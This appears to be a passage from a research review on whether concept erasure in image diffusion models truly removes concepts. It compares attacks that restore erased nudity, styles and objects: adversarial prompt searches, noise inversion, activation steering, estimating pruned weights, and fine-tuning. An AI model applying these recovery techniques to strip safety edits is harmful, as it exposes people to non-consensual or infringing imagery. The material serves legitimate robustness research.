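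The third probe adds extra random noise after each denoising step, so that generation strays further from its usual path. It needs no search and no example picture. In one case it recovered a church from the gradient-ascent and STEREO models after both text searches had failed. The rates in the table somewhat overstate how often a single run succeeds, because the researchers ran the probe several times and kept the image that best matched the concept. But simply switching to an ordinary sampler that adds a moderate amount of noise can also bring concepts back. One standard sampler produced the erased concept in 13% of images for ESD-u, 17% for UCE and 20% for ESD-x, while the deterministic sampler used in most tests produced it close to 0% of the time.

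The last family of tests tracks what the model draws as the edit gets stronger. Under gradient ascent and Task Vector, the images moved steadily towards one consistent substitute. This fits the idea that the prompt still guides the model to the region where the concept was, but the concept is no longer there. Under ESD, the substitutes varied widely. Lu and colleagues concede that avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute, so this is supporting evidence at best.

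After the three edits that best resisted the text searches, the model drew unrelated concepts recognisably only 52% to 60% of the time, compared with 70% to 75% after the other edits. General damage may explain some of this resistance. It is unlikely to explain all of it for gradient ascent, since that model still drew about half of the unrelated concepts and almost none of the erased ones. But "destruction" is an ambiguous label here, because it can mean the loss of one concept or of many.

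The attack results only partly match what the designs of SalUn and ConceptPrune suggest. SalUn might be expected to avoid concepts, because its loss links one prompt to another, while ConceptPrune might be expected to come closer to destroying them, because a zeroed weight stays at zero for every prompt.

### Searching for prompts against ConceptPrune and SalUn

Chavhan and colleagues tested ConceptPrune with UnlearnDiffAtk and listed its results beside those of other methods. The table gives attack success rates (%), so lower is better. For Van Gogh, an attack succeeds if a style classifier ranks him first or, under the more lenient criterion, in the top three.

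| Method | Parachute | Tench | Garbage truck | Church | Van Gogh, first | Van Gogh, top three | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 43.0 | 22.0 | 38.0 | 68.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| ESD | 54.0 | 36.0 | 24.0 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 76.0 | 76.1 |
| SalUn | 74.0 | 14.0 | 42.0 | 62.0 | – | – | – |
| Scissorhands | 24.0 | 8.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | – | – | 22.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 14.0 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 2.0 | 24.6 | 21.1 |
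| ConceptPrune | 34.0 | 16.1 | 0.0 | 21.7 | 2.4 | 24.4 | 64.8 |

Across the four objects, the attack succeeded against ConceptPrune 18% of the time on average, much less often than against UCE (43%) or ESD (44%). The paper describes ConceptPrune's attack success rate (ASR) on styles and objects as "close to 0% ASR". That is accurate for garbage trucks and the strict version of the Van Gogh test, but not for the lenient version or the other three objects, where the attack worked between 16% and 34% of the time.

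The comparison may not be exact, because Chavhan and colleagues probably tested ConceptPrune, their own method, on a different number of prompts. The object figures for SalUn, Scissorhands and AdvUnlearn are all even whole-number percentages, as they would be with 50 prompts per object, but ConceptPrune's 16.1% and 21.7% can't come from 50 prompts.

ConceptPrune failed most clearly on nudity. Pruning cut the number of nude images from ordinary I2P prompts by 94%, but the attack still found a prompt that produced one 64.8% of the time. The model therefore still has other ways to produce nude images, as in the earlier OR-gate example. With Yang and colleagues' learned mask, which removes far fewer weights, the same attack succeeded 14% of the time in their own tests, so ConceptPrune's weakness here isn't caused by removing too few weights.

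SalUn did badly on objects, averaging 48%. This was slightly worse than UCE and ESD, neither of which chooses weights separately for each concept. Tench was the only object on which SalUn did well, at 14%. Scissorhands averaged 10%. The gap between the two methods is consistent with Wu and Harandi's finding that a classifier relearned forgotten images much sooner after SalUn than after Scissorhands.

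For nudity the order reverses. In *AEGIS*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested SalUn and ESD on Stable Diffusion 1.4. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 11.3% of the time against SalUn and 73.2% against ESD. P4D, the other token search, succeeded 19.9% of the time against SalUn and 87.9% against ESD. But SalUn's FID was 33.62, about twice the unedited model's 16.7, and no other method in the comparison exceeded 20. Some of SalUn's resistance may come from drawing people poorly in general. Li and colleagues left Scissorhands out of the comparison because it did too poorly at preserving other concepts.

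AdvUnlearn is the most useful comparison for ConceptPrune. During training, it repeatedly searches for prompts that bring back the erased concept and trains the model to resist them. It beat ConceptPrune by a wide margin on nudity and did better on three of the four objects. ConceptPrune did better on garbage trucks, and the two were level on Van Gogh. In the style tests, the two methods did about equally well on everyday captions, with an FID of 16.9 for both and CLIP similarities of 29.7 and 29.9. For removing a painter's style, ConceptPrune offers similar protection with much less computation because it needs no training.

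The nudity gap depends on which part of the model AdvUnlearn trains. When Li and colleagues applied it to the U-Net, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 64.8% of the time, the same rate as for ConceptPrune. AdvUnlearn can also train the text encoder, and the 21.1% probably comes from that version. If so, the lower rate may be largely due to blocking prompts before they reach the U-Net. That is a good defence against attacks on the prompt, but it is little evidence of what the U-Net can still generate.

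### Ready-made prompts and fitted text vectors

Chavhan and colleagues also tested ConceptPrune on two published sets of attack prompts, where it looks much safer. It reduced the number of nude images by 95.6% on prompts from MMA-Diffusion and by 85.2% on prompts from Ring-A-Bell, compared with 93.7% and 85.8% for AdvUnlearn. The two methods are nearly tied on these ready-made prompts, even though a search aimed at the edited model succeeds three times as often against ConceptPrune as against AdvUnlearn. Ready-made prompts test only whether the pruned model resists attacks that were found using another model.

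The results from Concept Inversion are harder to explain. This test fits a text vector to pictures of the erased object, uses the vector to generate 500 images, and counts how many a classifier recognises as that object.

| Erased object | ESD (%) | UCE (%) | Forget-Me-Not (%) | ConceptPrune (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tench | 59.7 | 20.6 | 60.6 | 0.0 |
| Church | 87.4 | 82.2 | 0.0 | 11.0 |
| Parachute | 94.2 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 0.0 |
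| Garbage truck | 57.0 | 89.6 | 69.6 | 6.8 |

ConceptPrune's average of 4.5% is far below the others. For parachutes, however, Concept Inversion's fitted vector never worked, while UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 34% of the time. Going by Lu and colleagues' tests, one would expect the opposite, since fitted vectors were the stronger probe against UCE and ESD. The two rates measure different things, because UnlearnDiffAtk runs a new search for each prompt, whereas Concept Inversion has to find one vector that works across hundreds of images. The zero for parachutes could also come from a search that ended too early.

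Another reason not to rely on those zeros is that fitted vectors recovered 72% of memorised pictures after Kowalczuk and colleagues had pruned feed-forward layers with Wanda's score. This kind of pruning therefore doesn't make a model immune to such vectors. Running longer searches from several starting points on ConceptPrune's models would help show whether the zeros are reliable.

Erasing several objects at once seemed to make ConceptPrune more resistant to attack. UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 6% of the time after the joint edit, compared with 22% for UCE. The classifier had recognised the erased objects in 7% of ConceptPrune's images without any attack, so either the attack apparently achieved nothing or the two figures come from different prompts. The joint edit zeroes more weights than any single edit, which could make every object harder to recover.

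### Why nudity counts differ between papers

Papers that start from nearly the same unedited model report different amounts of nudity on the I2P prompts, and they measure it in different ways. For the unedited model, Chavhan and colleagues count 796 prompts that led to a nude image, while Yang and colleagues count 817 exposed body parts and Sun, Zhong and colleagues count 665 in *ActErase*. A picture with an exposed belly and two exposed feet could add one to the count of prompts and three to the count of body parts.

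The list of body parts matters at least as much. Yang and colleagues' 817 detections include armpits, bellies and feet, and only 343 were of breasts or genitalia. NudeNet also gives each detection a confidence score, and a lower cutoff produces a higher count. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) requires a score of at least 0.6. The count also depends on the model version, random seed and sampler settings, which change the pictures themselves.

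Yang and colleagues' mask left 19 detections and ConceptPrune left 47 images, but these counts therefore don't show that the mask removes more than twice as much nudity. Percentage reductions are safer to compare. Four papers report ESD's effect on I2P, with counts of 134, 122 and 123 left in three of them, and the reductions are all between 82% and 88%. But percentages can also differ between papers. Chavhan and colleagues report an 86% reduction for UCE, while Sun, Zhong and colleagues report 73%.

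Attack success rates for the same erasure method also differ between papers. UnlearnDiffAtk's success rate at recovering nudity from UCE is 93.2% in ConceptPrune's paper and 79.6% in Li and colleagues' tests. For Receler, another erasure method, the rates are 92.1% and 64.8%. Differences of ten or twenty points between methods therefore mean little unless the same team tested both in the same way.

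### Searching for the starting noise

Most attacks don't change the starting noise. In *Memories of Forgotten Concepts*, Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues (2024) instead kept the ordinary caption and searched for noise that would make an edited model reproduce a given picture of the erased concept. They used inversion, which runs the denoising process backwards from a finished picture to approximate its starting noise.

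The researchers tested nine erasure methods on six concepts in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Two of the methods, SalUn and Scissorhands, select weights by sensitivity. These two were tested on nudity and four objects but not on Van Gogh. The test did not include ConceptPrune or learned masks.

Finding some noise that works isn't enough, because the model might never meet such noise in practice. Rusanovsky and colleagues therefore measured how typical it was. Let $E$ be the distribution of likelihood scores for the noise behind pictures of the erased concept, $R$ the same for everyday photographs, and $\mathcal{N}$ the same for ordinary random noise. Their relative distance is

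$$d(E,R) = \frac{\text{EMD}(E,\mathcal{N})}{\text{EMD}(R,\mathcal{N})}$$

where EMD, the earth mover's distance, measures how much one distribution would have to shift to match another. A value near 1 means that the erased concept needs noise about as typical as everyday photographs do. A successful erasure should give a much higher value. They measured the match between the reproduced and original pictures in decibels (dB), where higher is closer, and treated 25 or more as high quality.

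| Concept | Match, unedited (dB) | Match, SalUn (dB) | Match, Scissorhands (dB) | Distance, unedited | Distance, SalUn | Distance, Scissorhands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 34.21 | 34.05 | 34.32 | 1.37 | 1.39 | 0.80 |
| Church | 28.71 | 28.74 | 28.71 | 2.06 | 1.78 | 2.17 |
| Parachute | 32.47 | 32.50 | 32.48 | 2.17 | 1.77 | 2.22 |
| Tench | 31.41 | 31.41 | 31.41 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 1.03 |
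| Garbage truck | 28.97 | 28.98 | 29.01 | 1.98 | 1.71 | 1.05 |

By these measures, the model edited with SalUn reproduced the pictures as closely as the unedited model did, and its relative distance was lower for churches, parachutes and garbage trucks. A detector found nudity in all the nude images that both models reproduced. Rusanovsky and colleagues conclude that the nine methods did not truly erase the concepts.

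The relative distance hides some damage, however. After Scissorhands removed nudity, the noise needed for everyday photographs was about 12 times as far from ordinary noise as in the unedited model. The noise needed for nude pictures was only about seven times as far, so the relative distance fell below 1. The edit had changed the model's behaviour a great deal, but not selectively.

Many different noise patterns can also produce roughly the same picture. The researchers tested five pictures per concept, running ten searches for each picture from unrelated photographs. Each search found a different noise pattern that roughly reproduced the picture. For SalUn's nudity edit, the average match was 29.2 dB, close to the unedited model's 29.5 dB. The researchers suggest that full erasure may be intractable because an edit would have to deal with a huge number of such noise patterns.

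That conclusion depends on whether the model or the noise supplies the concept. Inversion starts from a picture that already shows a church, and the resulting noise may carry much of the layout. To check this, the researchers cut a church picture into small squares, shuffled them and inverted the result. The edited model then produced a version of the shuffled picture. When the researchers put its squares back in order, it still matched the word "church" fairly well by CLIP's measure, although a classifier no longer recognised it. The model had not learned shuffled churches, so the match probably came from the noise.

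Rusanovsky and colleagues reply that the test distinguishes between the two cases. The match was only 15 dB for the shuffled picture, compared with 26.3 dB for the intact church, and the shuffled one needed noise that was less typical. This shows that the method works worse on unnatural pictures, but not that it would work worse on a natural picture of something the model had never learned. Nine very different edits gave nearly the same matches as no edit, which could mean that every edit failed or that the measure hardly responds to what a model has learned.

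A different inversion method did reveal an effect of SalUn's edit. The match between nude pictures and their reconstructions fell from 30.1 dB in the unedited model to 27.0 dB in the edited one, and the detector found nudity in 86% of the reconstructions instead of 99%. The tests did not include a model trained without the concept as a control. Fan and colleagues had already trained a small model without airplanes, and inverting airplane pictures in it would show how well the noise input alone can reproduce a picture when the model never learned the concept.

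### Adding activations from the original model

In November 2026, Shi and colleagues introduced SAE-Audit, which alters the activations during generation while leaving the prompt, starting noise and weights unchanged. SAE stands for sparse autoencoder, a network that expresses a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list.

They first compared matched prompts, such as a cat and a dog in the same street, and found the features that distinguished them in the original model. They then selected the features whose difference had shrunk in the edited model. From the original model's values for those features they built a fixed pattern $d$, which they added to the edited model's activations $h$:

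$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

Here α sets the pattern's strength. The pattern is the same for every prompt and every position in the picture. The control adds patterns of equal size made from random features.

The audit covered six erasure methods and 13 concepts on Stable Diffusion 1.4. None of the six was SalUn, ConceptPrune or a learned mask. Of the 78 combinations, 11 had too few usable cases, mostly because the edited model still generated the concept from an ordinary prompt. In the other 67, Shi and colleagues counted a concept as recovered if a detector found it at least 20 percentage points more often than with random features and the difference in scores was statistically significant.

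| Kind of concept | Combinations tested | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Objects and nudity | 28 | 26 |
| Artistic styles | 19 | 5 |
| Copyrighted characters and logos | 20 | 9 |

These totals include successes under either of two rules for choosing the layers. One rule alone recovered 22 combinations and the other recovered 37. Shi and colleagues call the results exploratory because they had seen some test results before they finalized parts of the method.

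A new test, with everything fixed in advance, gave a weaker result. After a UCE edit that erased cats, the detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images with the added pattern and in none with the random one. This 15-point gain falls short of the original threshold, although only 21 of 48 images from the unedited model passed the detector. In a separate sample, human judges found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20 images with the pattern and 1 of 20 with the random control. On FLUX, with English springer as the erased concept, the difference was small, at 11 of 48 with the pattern and 8 of 48 with the control.

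Some of the original recoveries were also overstated. Bicycle frames filled the picture and crowded out the person the prompt had asked for, and some cat images contained only fur. After an ESD-x edit, the detector recognised the style of Georges Seurat, who painted in small dots, in 94% of images. Adding "a pointillist painting" to the detector's possible answers reduced that figure to 19%.

A deeper difficulty is that the pattern comes from a model that can still generate the concept. In an early version of the audit, Shi and colleagues tested what the pattern does by itself by adding the cat pattern to an ESD-x model while prompting it for dogs.

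| Image requested | Pattern added | Images with a cat | Images with the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | None | 2 of 40 | 32 of 40 |
| Dog | Random | 3 of 40 | 35 of 40 |
| Dog | Cat | 29 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Truck | None | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Truck | Random | 0 of 40 | 25 of 40 |
| Truck | Cat | 5 of 40 | 22 of 40 |

The prompts never mentioned cats, so the pattern must have introduced them. When the same procedure produces a cat from a cat prompt, it may also be adding the concept rather than recovering something the edit had hidden. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unresolved how much information remains after erasure.

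Still, the pattern combines just 30 features and has no spatial layout, so the edited network must do much of the drawing itself, including putting eyes, ears and fur in sensible places. Most likely, these models could still draw a cat given the right signal, and the edit had weakened that signal. That would be unsurprising for UCE, which changes only the matrices that bring text into the image. ConceptPrune cuts weights in the feed-forward layers, where some of the drawing may happen, so we can't assume the same result holds for it.

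Adding the cat pattern to a model trained without cats would be a weak control, because even a failure to draw a cat would be hard to interpret. A separately trained model would arrange its internal features differently, so the pattern probably wouldn't correspond to anything in it.

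## Whether the concept can be restored from the edited weights

Other researchers have changed the edited weights themselves, rather than the model's input, to find out whether the edit destroyed the model's knowledge of the concept. If the concept returns after training on pictures of it, the model may have learned it again, but if it returns without any such pictures, much of the knowledge must have survived the edit.

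### Estimating the missing weights

ConceptPrune sets its selected weights to exactly zero, and a trained weight is almost never exactly zero, so anyone with the pruned file can see which weights it cut. In *Roots Beneath the Cut*, Zhang and colleagues showed that this is a weakness, because the weights in a trained matrix are related and those that remain can be used to estimate much of what is missing. The recovery needs no images and no training, and takes about seven minutes.

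The estimates had the right sign for more than 70% of the cut weights, against 50% for guessing. Among the fifth of the weights with the largest estimates, 96% had the right sign. Signs mattered more than sizes. When Zhang and colleagues gave the cut weights their true sizes but random signs, the model drew the erased objects even less recognisably than the pruned model did. The objects came back much better when the weights had their true signs but random sizes. This makes sense because a weight with the wrong sign subtracts from an output that it should add to.

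The table compares the unedited model, the pruned model and the model with estimated weights. The last column is the gain from recovery divided by the loss from pruning.

| Concept and measure | Unedited | After ConceptPrune | After recovery | Share of loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve objects, average recognised | 93% | 8% | 54% | 54% |
| Parachute, recognised | 94% | 6% | 71% | 74% |
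| French horn, recognised | 99% | 2% | 26% | 25% |
| Nude images, 4,703 I2P prompts | 461 | 74 | 118 | 11% |
| Nude images, 1,000 MMA-Diffusion prompts | 785 | 57 | 172 | 16% |
| Nude images, 101 Ring-A-Bell prompts | 101 | 22 | 57 | 44% |

The unedited figures for MMA-Diffusion and Ring-A-Bell come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives 57 and 22, which looks like a misprint because the figures after pruning are the same. The appendix figures imply that pruning cut nude images by 93% and 78%, fairly close to the 95.6% and 85.2% that Chavhan and colleagues reported.

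Recovery worked much better for objects than for nudity. On I2P, it brought back only about a ninth of the lost nudity detections, and that result depended on one setting of the procedure. The appendix lists 120, 78 and 50 detections for three values of that setting. The value used for the object results gave 78, only four more than the pruned model's 74, and the last value gave fewer than the pruned model.

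How well erased objects could be restored depended on the same setting. One value raised recognition of golf balls to 75%, compared with 56% in the main results, but left gas pumps at 5% and churches at 12%. Tuning the setting for each object could therefore improve on the 54% average, but would require knowing which object to look for.

Styles seemed to return more fully. Average CLIP similarity to the style prompts was 0.31 for the unedited model, 0.25 after pruning and 0.30 after recovery. For Van Gogh, similarity returned to the unedited level of 0.33. However, CLIP similarity doesn't separate brushwork from subject matter.

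Filling in the weights also repaired some of the damage to other objects, so a general improvement in the pictures may explain part of the recovery. That part is probably small, because pruning had lowered scores by 13 points for the other classes and by 85 points for the erased classes.

Zhang and colleagues also tried rounding the pruned model's weights to 4 bits, which can undo unlearning in language models by erasing small weight changes. This raised average recognition only to 12%, which is unsurprising because rounding leaves the pruned weights at zero.

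For objects, this is strong evidence that zeroing the selected weights does not destroy the knowledge. The recovery used no pictures of parachutes and no weights or activations from the original model. In the audit by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, the added pattern came from the unedited model. The positions of the zeros do supply some information, since ConceptPrune chose which weights to zero based on their response to the concept. The pruned network can hardly draw a parachute as it stands, but its weights contain enough information to rebuild much of that ability.

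Resistance to attack prompts did not predict this. ConceptPrune resisted such prompts better than the other methods that Xiahou and colleagues tested with them.

The recovery is limited as a practical threat because it requires full access to the weights. Zhang and colleagues also assumed that the attacker already knew which concept was missing, and they erased only one concept at a time, so all the zeroed weights belonged to the same concept. An attacker could just download the original Stable Diffusion model, so the weakness matters more when a developer publishes only the pruned version.

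### Hiding the cuts

Zhang and colleagues propose replacing the zeros with small random values, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The pruned positions would then look like ordinary weights. Suppose a share $q$ of the weights are such replacements, with a spread (standard deviation) of $\sigma_M$, and the untouched weights have a spread of $\sigma_U$. Among the weights within a distance $w$ of zero, the share that are replacements is

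$$p(w) = \frac{q\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\sigma_M}\right)}{q\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\sigma_M}\right) + (1-q)\,\text{erf}\!\left(\frac{w}{\sqrt{2}\sigma_U}\right)}$$

where erf is the error function, which here gives the fraction of a bell curve that lies within that distance of its centre.

For example, suppose 2% of the weights are replacements. If they have the same spread as the untouched weights, they also make up 2% of the weights near zero, so searching there doesn't help find them. If their spread is a hundredth as large, they make up about two thirds of the weights closest to zero, and at a thousandth they make up 95%. Larger replacement values are therefore harder to find, but they also send more random signal through the network and eventually spoil its images.

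In tests on the twelve objects, random values of most sizes left the erasure about as strong as before, with 7% to 10% of images still recognised. The largest values reduced this to 2% but also made the model worse at drawing other things. Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the objects from two defended versions. Recognition reached 6% with the smallest random values and 11% with much larger ones, compared with 54% when the cut weights were set to zero.

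The result for the smallest values is suspicious because, according to the formula, these should be the easiest to find. An attacker who looked for unusually small weights might do much better than 6%. The paper also describes the same list of sizes as variances in one place and standard deviations in another. A variance of one millionth is a standard deviation of one thousandth, so a developer who followed the wrong label could choose values a thousand times too small. Even if the defence works, it only hides which weights were removed, and the surviving weights still carry the same information about them.

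### What this means for SalUn

Zhang and colleagues claim that once someone has identified a concept's weights, their method can recover the concept "regardless of how the weights are manipulated". If so, it should also work on SalUn, which retrains its selected weights instead of setting them to zero.

In the experiment behind this claim, Zhang and colleagues selected weights with the gradient scores of SalUn and Scissorhands and then set them to zero, which is not how SalUn edits them. Recovery raised average recognition of the erased objects from 21% to 68% for SalUn's selection and from 21% to 66% for Scissorhands'. In Fan and colleagues' tests, a classifier recognised the erased object in only about 0.2% of images from a model edited with SalUn itself, so the zeroed version behaved quite differently even before recovery. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that the recovery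 method can fill in zeroed weights selected by different scores.

A real SalUn model has no missing weights for this method to fill in, and someone who has only the edited file can't tell which half of the weights SalUn retrained. But the retrained weights may still hold much of the concept, and later training could move them back towards their original values, so this doesn't mean that SalUn removes the concept more completely.

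Yang and colleagues' learned masks set roughly 10,000 weights to zero in the nudity experiment, so they may have the same weakness as ConceptPrune. Zhang and colleagues didn't test these masks.

### Training on unrelated images

People often fine-tune a published model to add a new subject or improve its pictures. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) found in *Unstable Unlearning* that this can bring back erased concepts even when the new training images are unrelated to them, an effect they call concept resurgence.

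They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, including SalUn and Scissorhands. In one task, they erased 100 celebrities and then trained the model on 250 generated pictures of ten other celebrities. The other tasks were to erase the film character Iron Man, objects (cars, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. The training after erasure ran for 1,000 steps and mostly used LoRA, which trains small add-on matrices instead of the model's original weights. The table shows how often automatic classifiers found the erased concept before and after this training, for five of the seven methods.

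| Method | Celebrities (%) | Iron Man (%) | Objects (%) | Unsafe content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0.0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| Scissorhands | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0.0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |

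The celebrity results are the clearest. A model can't learn one person's face from pictures of ten other people, so the erased faces must have survived the edit. SalUn's other results are less informative because it had hardly erased the objects or the unsafe content, and the rise for Iron Man was small.

It is more surprising that the celebrities returned after Scissorhands, because that method replaces the highest-scoring weights with random numbers. Training on other people could not have restored the faces if the model had stored them only in those weights. Wu and Harandi saw a small classifier relearn slowly, but that result evidently doesn't carry over to celebrities in Stable Diffusion.

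UCE held up far better, although it changes only the key and value matrices of cross-attention. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that it is robust because it maps the erased name directly to a more general concept. Lu and colleagues showed with fitted text vectors that the concept isn't gone, so a model can keep it suppressed through further training and still be able to draw it.

### Why unrelated training might undo an edit

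Suriyakumar and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation based on a much simpler model, which predicts the noise as $Wx_t$, where $W$ is a single matrix and $x_t$ is the noisy image. They represent perfect erasure by making $W$ zero in the directions that belong to the concept. In those directions, the gradient of the training loss is then

$$P_C\nabla L = -2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$$

where $P_C$ selects the concept's directions and $1-\alpha_t$ is the noise's share of the image. Because this gradient isn't zero, further training moves $W$ away from its erased state. They argue that some return is inevitable whenever the new images overlap with the erased concept.

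But changing $W$ doesn't necessarily bring the concept back. If the new images contain nothing in the concept's directions, training teaches the model to treat everything in those directions as noise and remove it. If the images contain some of the concept, the model can learn it from them. Neither case requires that knowledge survived the erasure, so the theory doesn't explain how training on ten celebrities could restore the faces of others.

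*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (Yuan, Zhao et al., 2025) gives an explanation that fits SalUn better. At low noise levels, the image still clearly shows the original concept, so the prediction for SalUn's substitute prompt makes a poor target and the loss doesn't converge. The edited model never reaches a stable minimum of its own, and the preservation term keeps its weights close to their original values, so ordinary training can restore the concept.

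Yuan and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with SalUn and then trained the model on images that included none of his work. The edited model began to generate images in his style again. As an alternative, they propose training the model to memorise different pictures for the erased prompt, which gives the loss a definite target.

### How much the new images matter

More recent tests found smaller effects. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased guns from Stable Diffusion and then fine-tuned the model on four pictures of a dog. When they had used ESD to erase guns, the share of attempts that produced a gun rose from 2% to 24% after fine-tuning with DreamBooth, a common way of teaching a model a particular subject, and to 6% and 10% with two other fine-tuning methods. When they had used UCE, the share rose from 8% to between 10% and 14%. None of the seven erasure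 methods they compared selects weights by their sensitivity to the concept.

The difference from the celebrity results may come from the training images. Four pictures of a dog have little in common with guns, while portraits of ten celebrities probably involve many of the weights used to generate other celebrities. The two experiments also differed in their concepts and amount of training, so comparing them can't show whether the images caused the difference.

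Li and colleagues tried to make erasure last by leaving 30 attention heads (parallel parts of an attention layer) unedited. They chose the heads that changed least when they fine-tuned the original model, reasoning that later training would tend to preserve and reuse these. After DreamBooth, their method's gun rate rose to only 6% with this protection, compared with a rise from 0% to 34% without it.

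The choice of heads mattered less than this suggests. Protecting either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable heads gave a rate of 4% after DreamBooth. Protecting the stable heads worked better under UnlearnDiffAtk, with a rate of 16% compared with 42% for random heads. But most of that gap existed before the fine-tuning, when the rates were 10% and 34%. As with SalUn's masks, limiting the edit seems to help whether or not the selection is meaningful.

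Some benchmarks now include this kind of test. *SPQR* (2025), for example, measures whether safety edits to image generators survive harmless fine-tuning.

### Training on the erased concept

Training on the concept itself brings it back more reliably, but its return is then weaker evidence that the knowledge survived. In *Erased or Dormant?*, Liu and Zhang (2025) erased the ten Imagenette objects with ESD and UCE, neither of which uses sensitivity scores. They then retrained each edited model in two ways, one using example pictures of the object and the other reversing ESD's loss to strengthen the model's response to the object's name.

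| Erasure method | Unedited (%) | After erasure (%) | After training on pictures (%) | After reversing ESD's loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 74.9 | 0.5 | 47.0 | 76.7 |
| UCE | 74.9 | 11.2 | 58.3 | 48.8 |

Retraining on the one object Liu and Zhang timed took less than seven minutes on a single consumer graphics card. That suggests the models still had a head start, but Liu and Zhang didn't measure how quickly a model that had never learned the objects would learn them. It is also unclear where the second method gets its information. The text describes it as using the erased model's own predictions, but the notation in the formula suggests that the unedited model supplies the target. If so, the edited model would be trained to draw the object again using the unedited model's predictions.

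An experiment on language models shows where a concept can reappear after its neurons are silenced. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) trained small models to recognise names of people, places and organisations. To remove the concept of place names, they ranked the neurons by Antverg and Belinkov's difference in average activation and silenced the top half.

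In DistilBERT, a model with 66 million weights, this reduced the F1 score for all kinds of names from 0.937 to 0.034. F1 combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its answers that are right, and a perfect score is 1. Two epochs of retraining brought the score back to 0.915. Other neurons, many of them in earlier layers, had taken over the concept. They tended to be neurons that already responded to similar words. For example, one that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Damascus" as well.

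The retraining data contained place names, so the model could relearn them from it. The ranking also didn't always find the neurons that mattered most. In DistilGPT2, another small model, silencing the selected half reduced F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while silencing a random half reduced it from 0.443 to 0.219. Still, the DistilBERT result is good evidence that a model can recover from losing neurons it depends on by shifting their function to other neurons.

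Harmless fine-tuning could also restore a concept removed by ConceptPrune. The method zeroes only the outgoing connections of certain neurons, so those neurons can still respond to the concept. Fine-tuning can change the zeroed weights unless someone holds them at zero, and even then other connections could take over their role. None of these fine-tuning experiments included ConceptPrune or a learned mask, so it is unknown how much harmless training it would take to bring back the concepts they remove.
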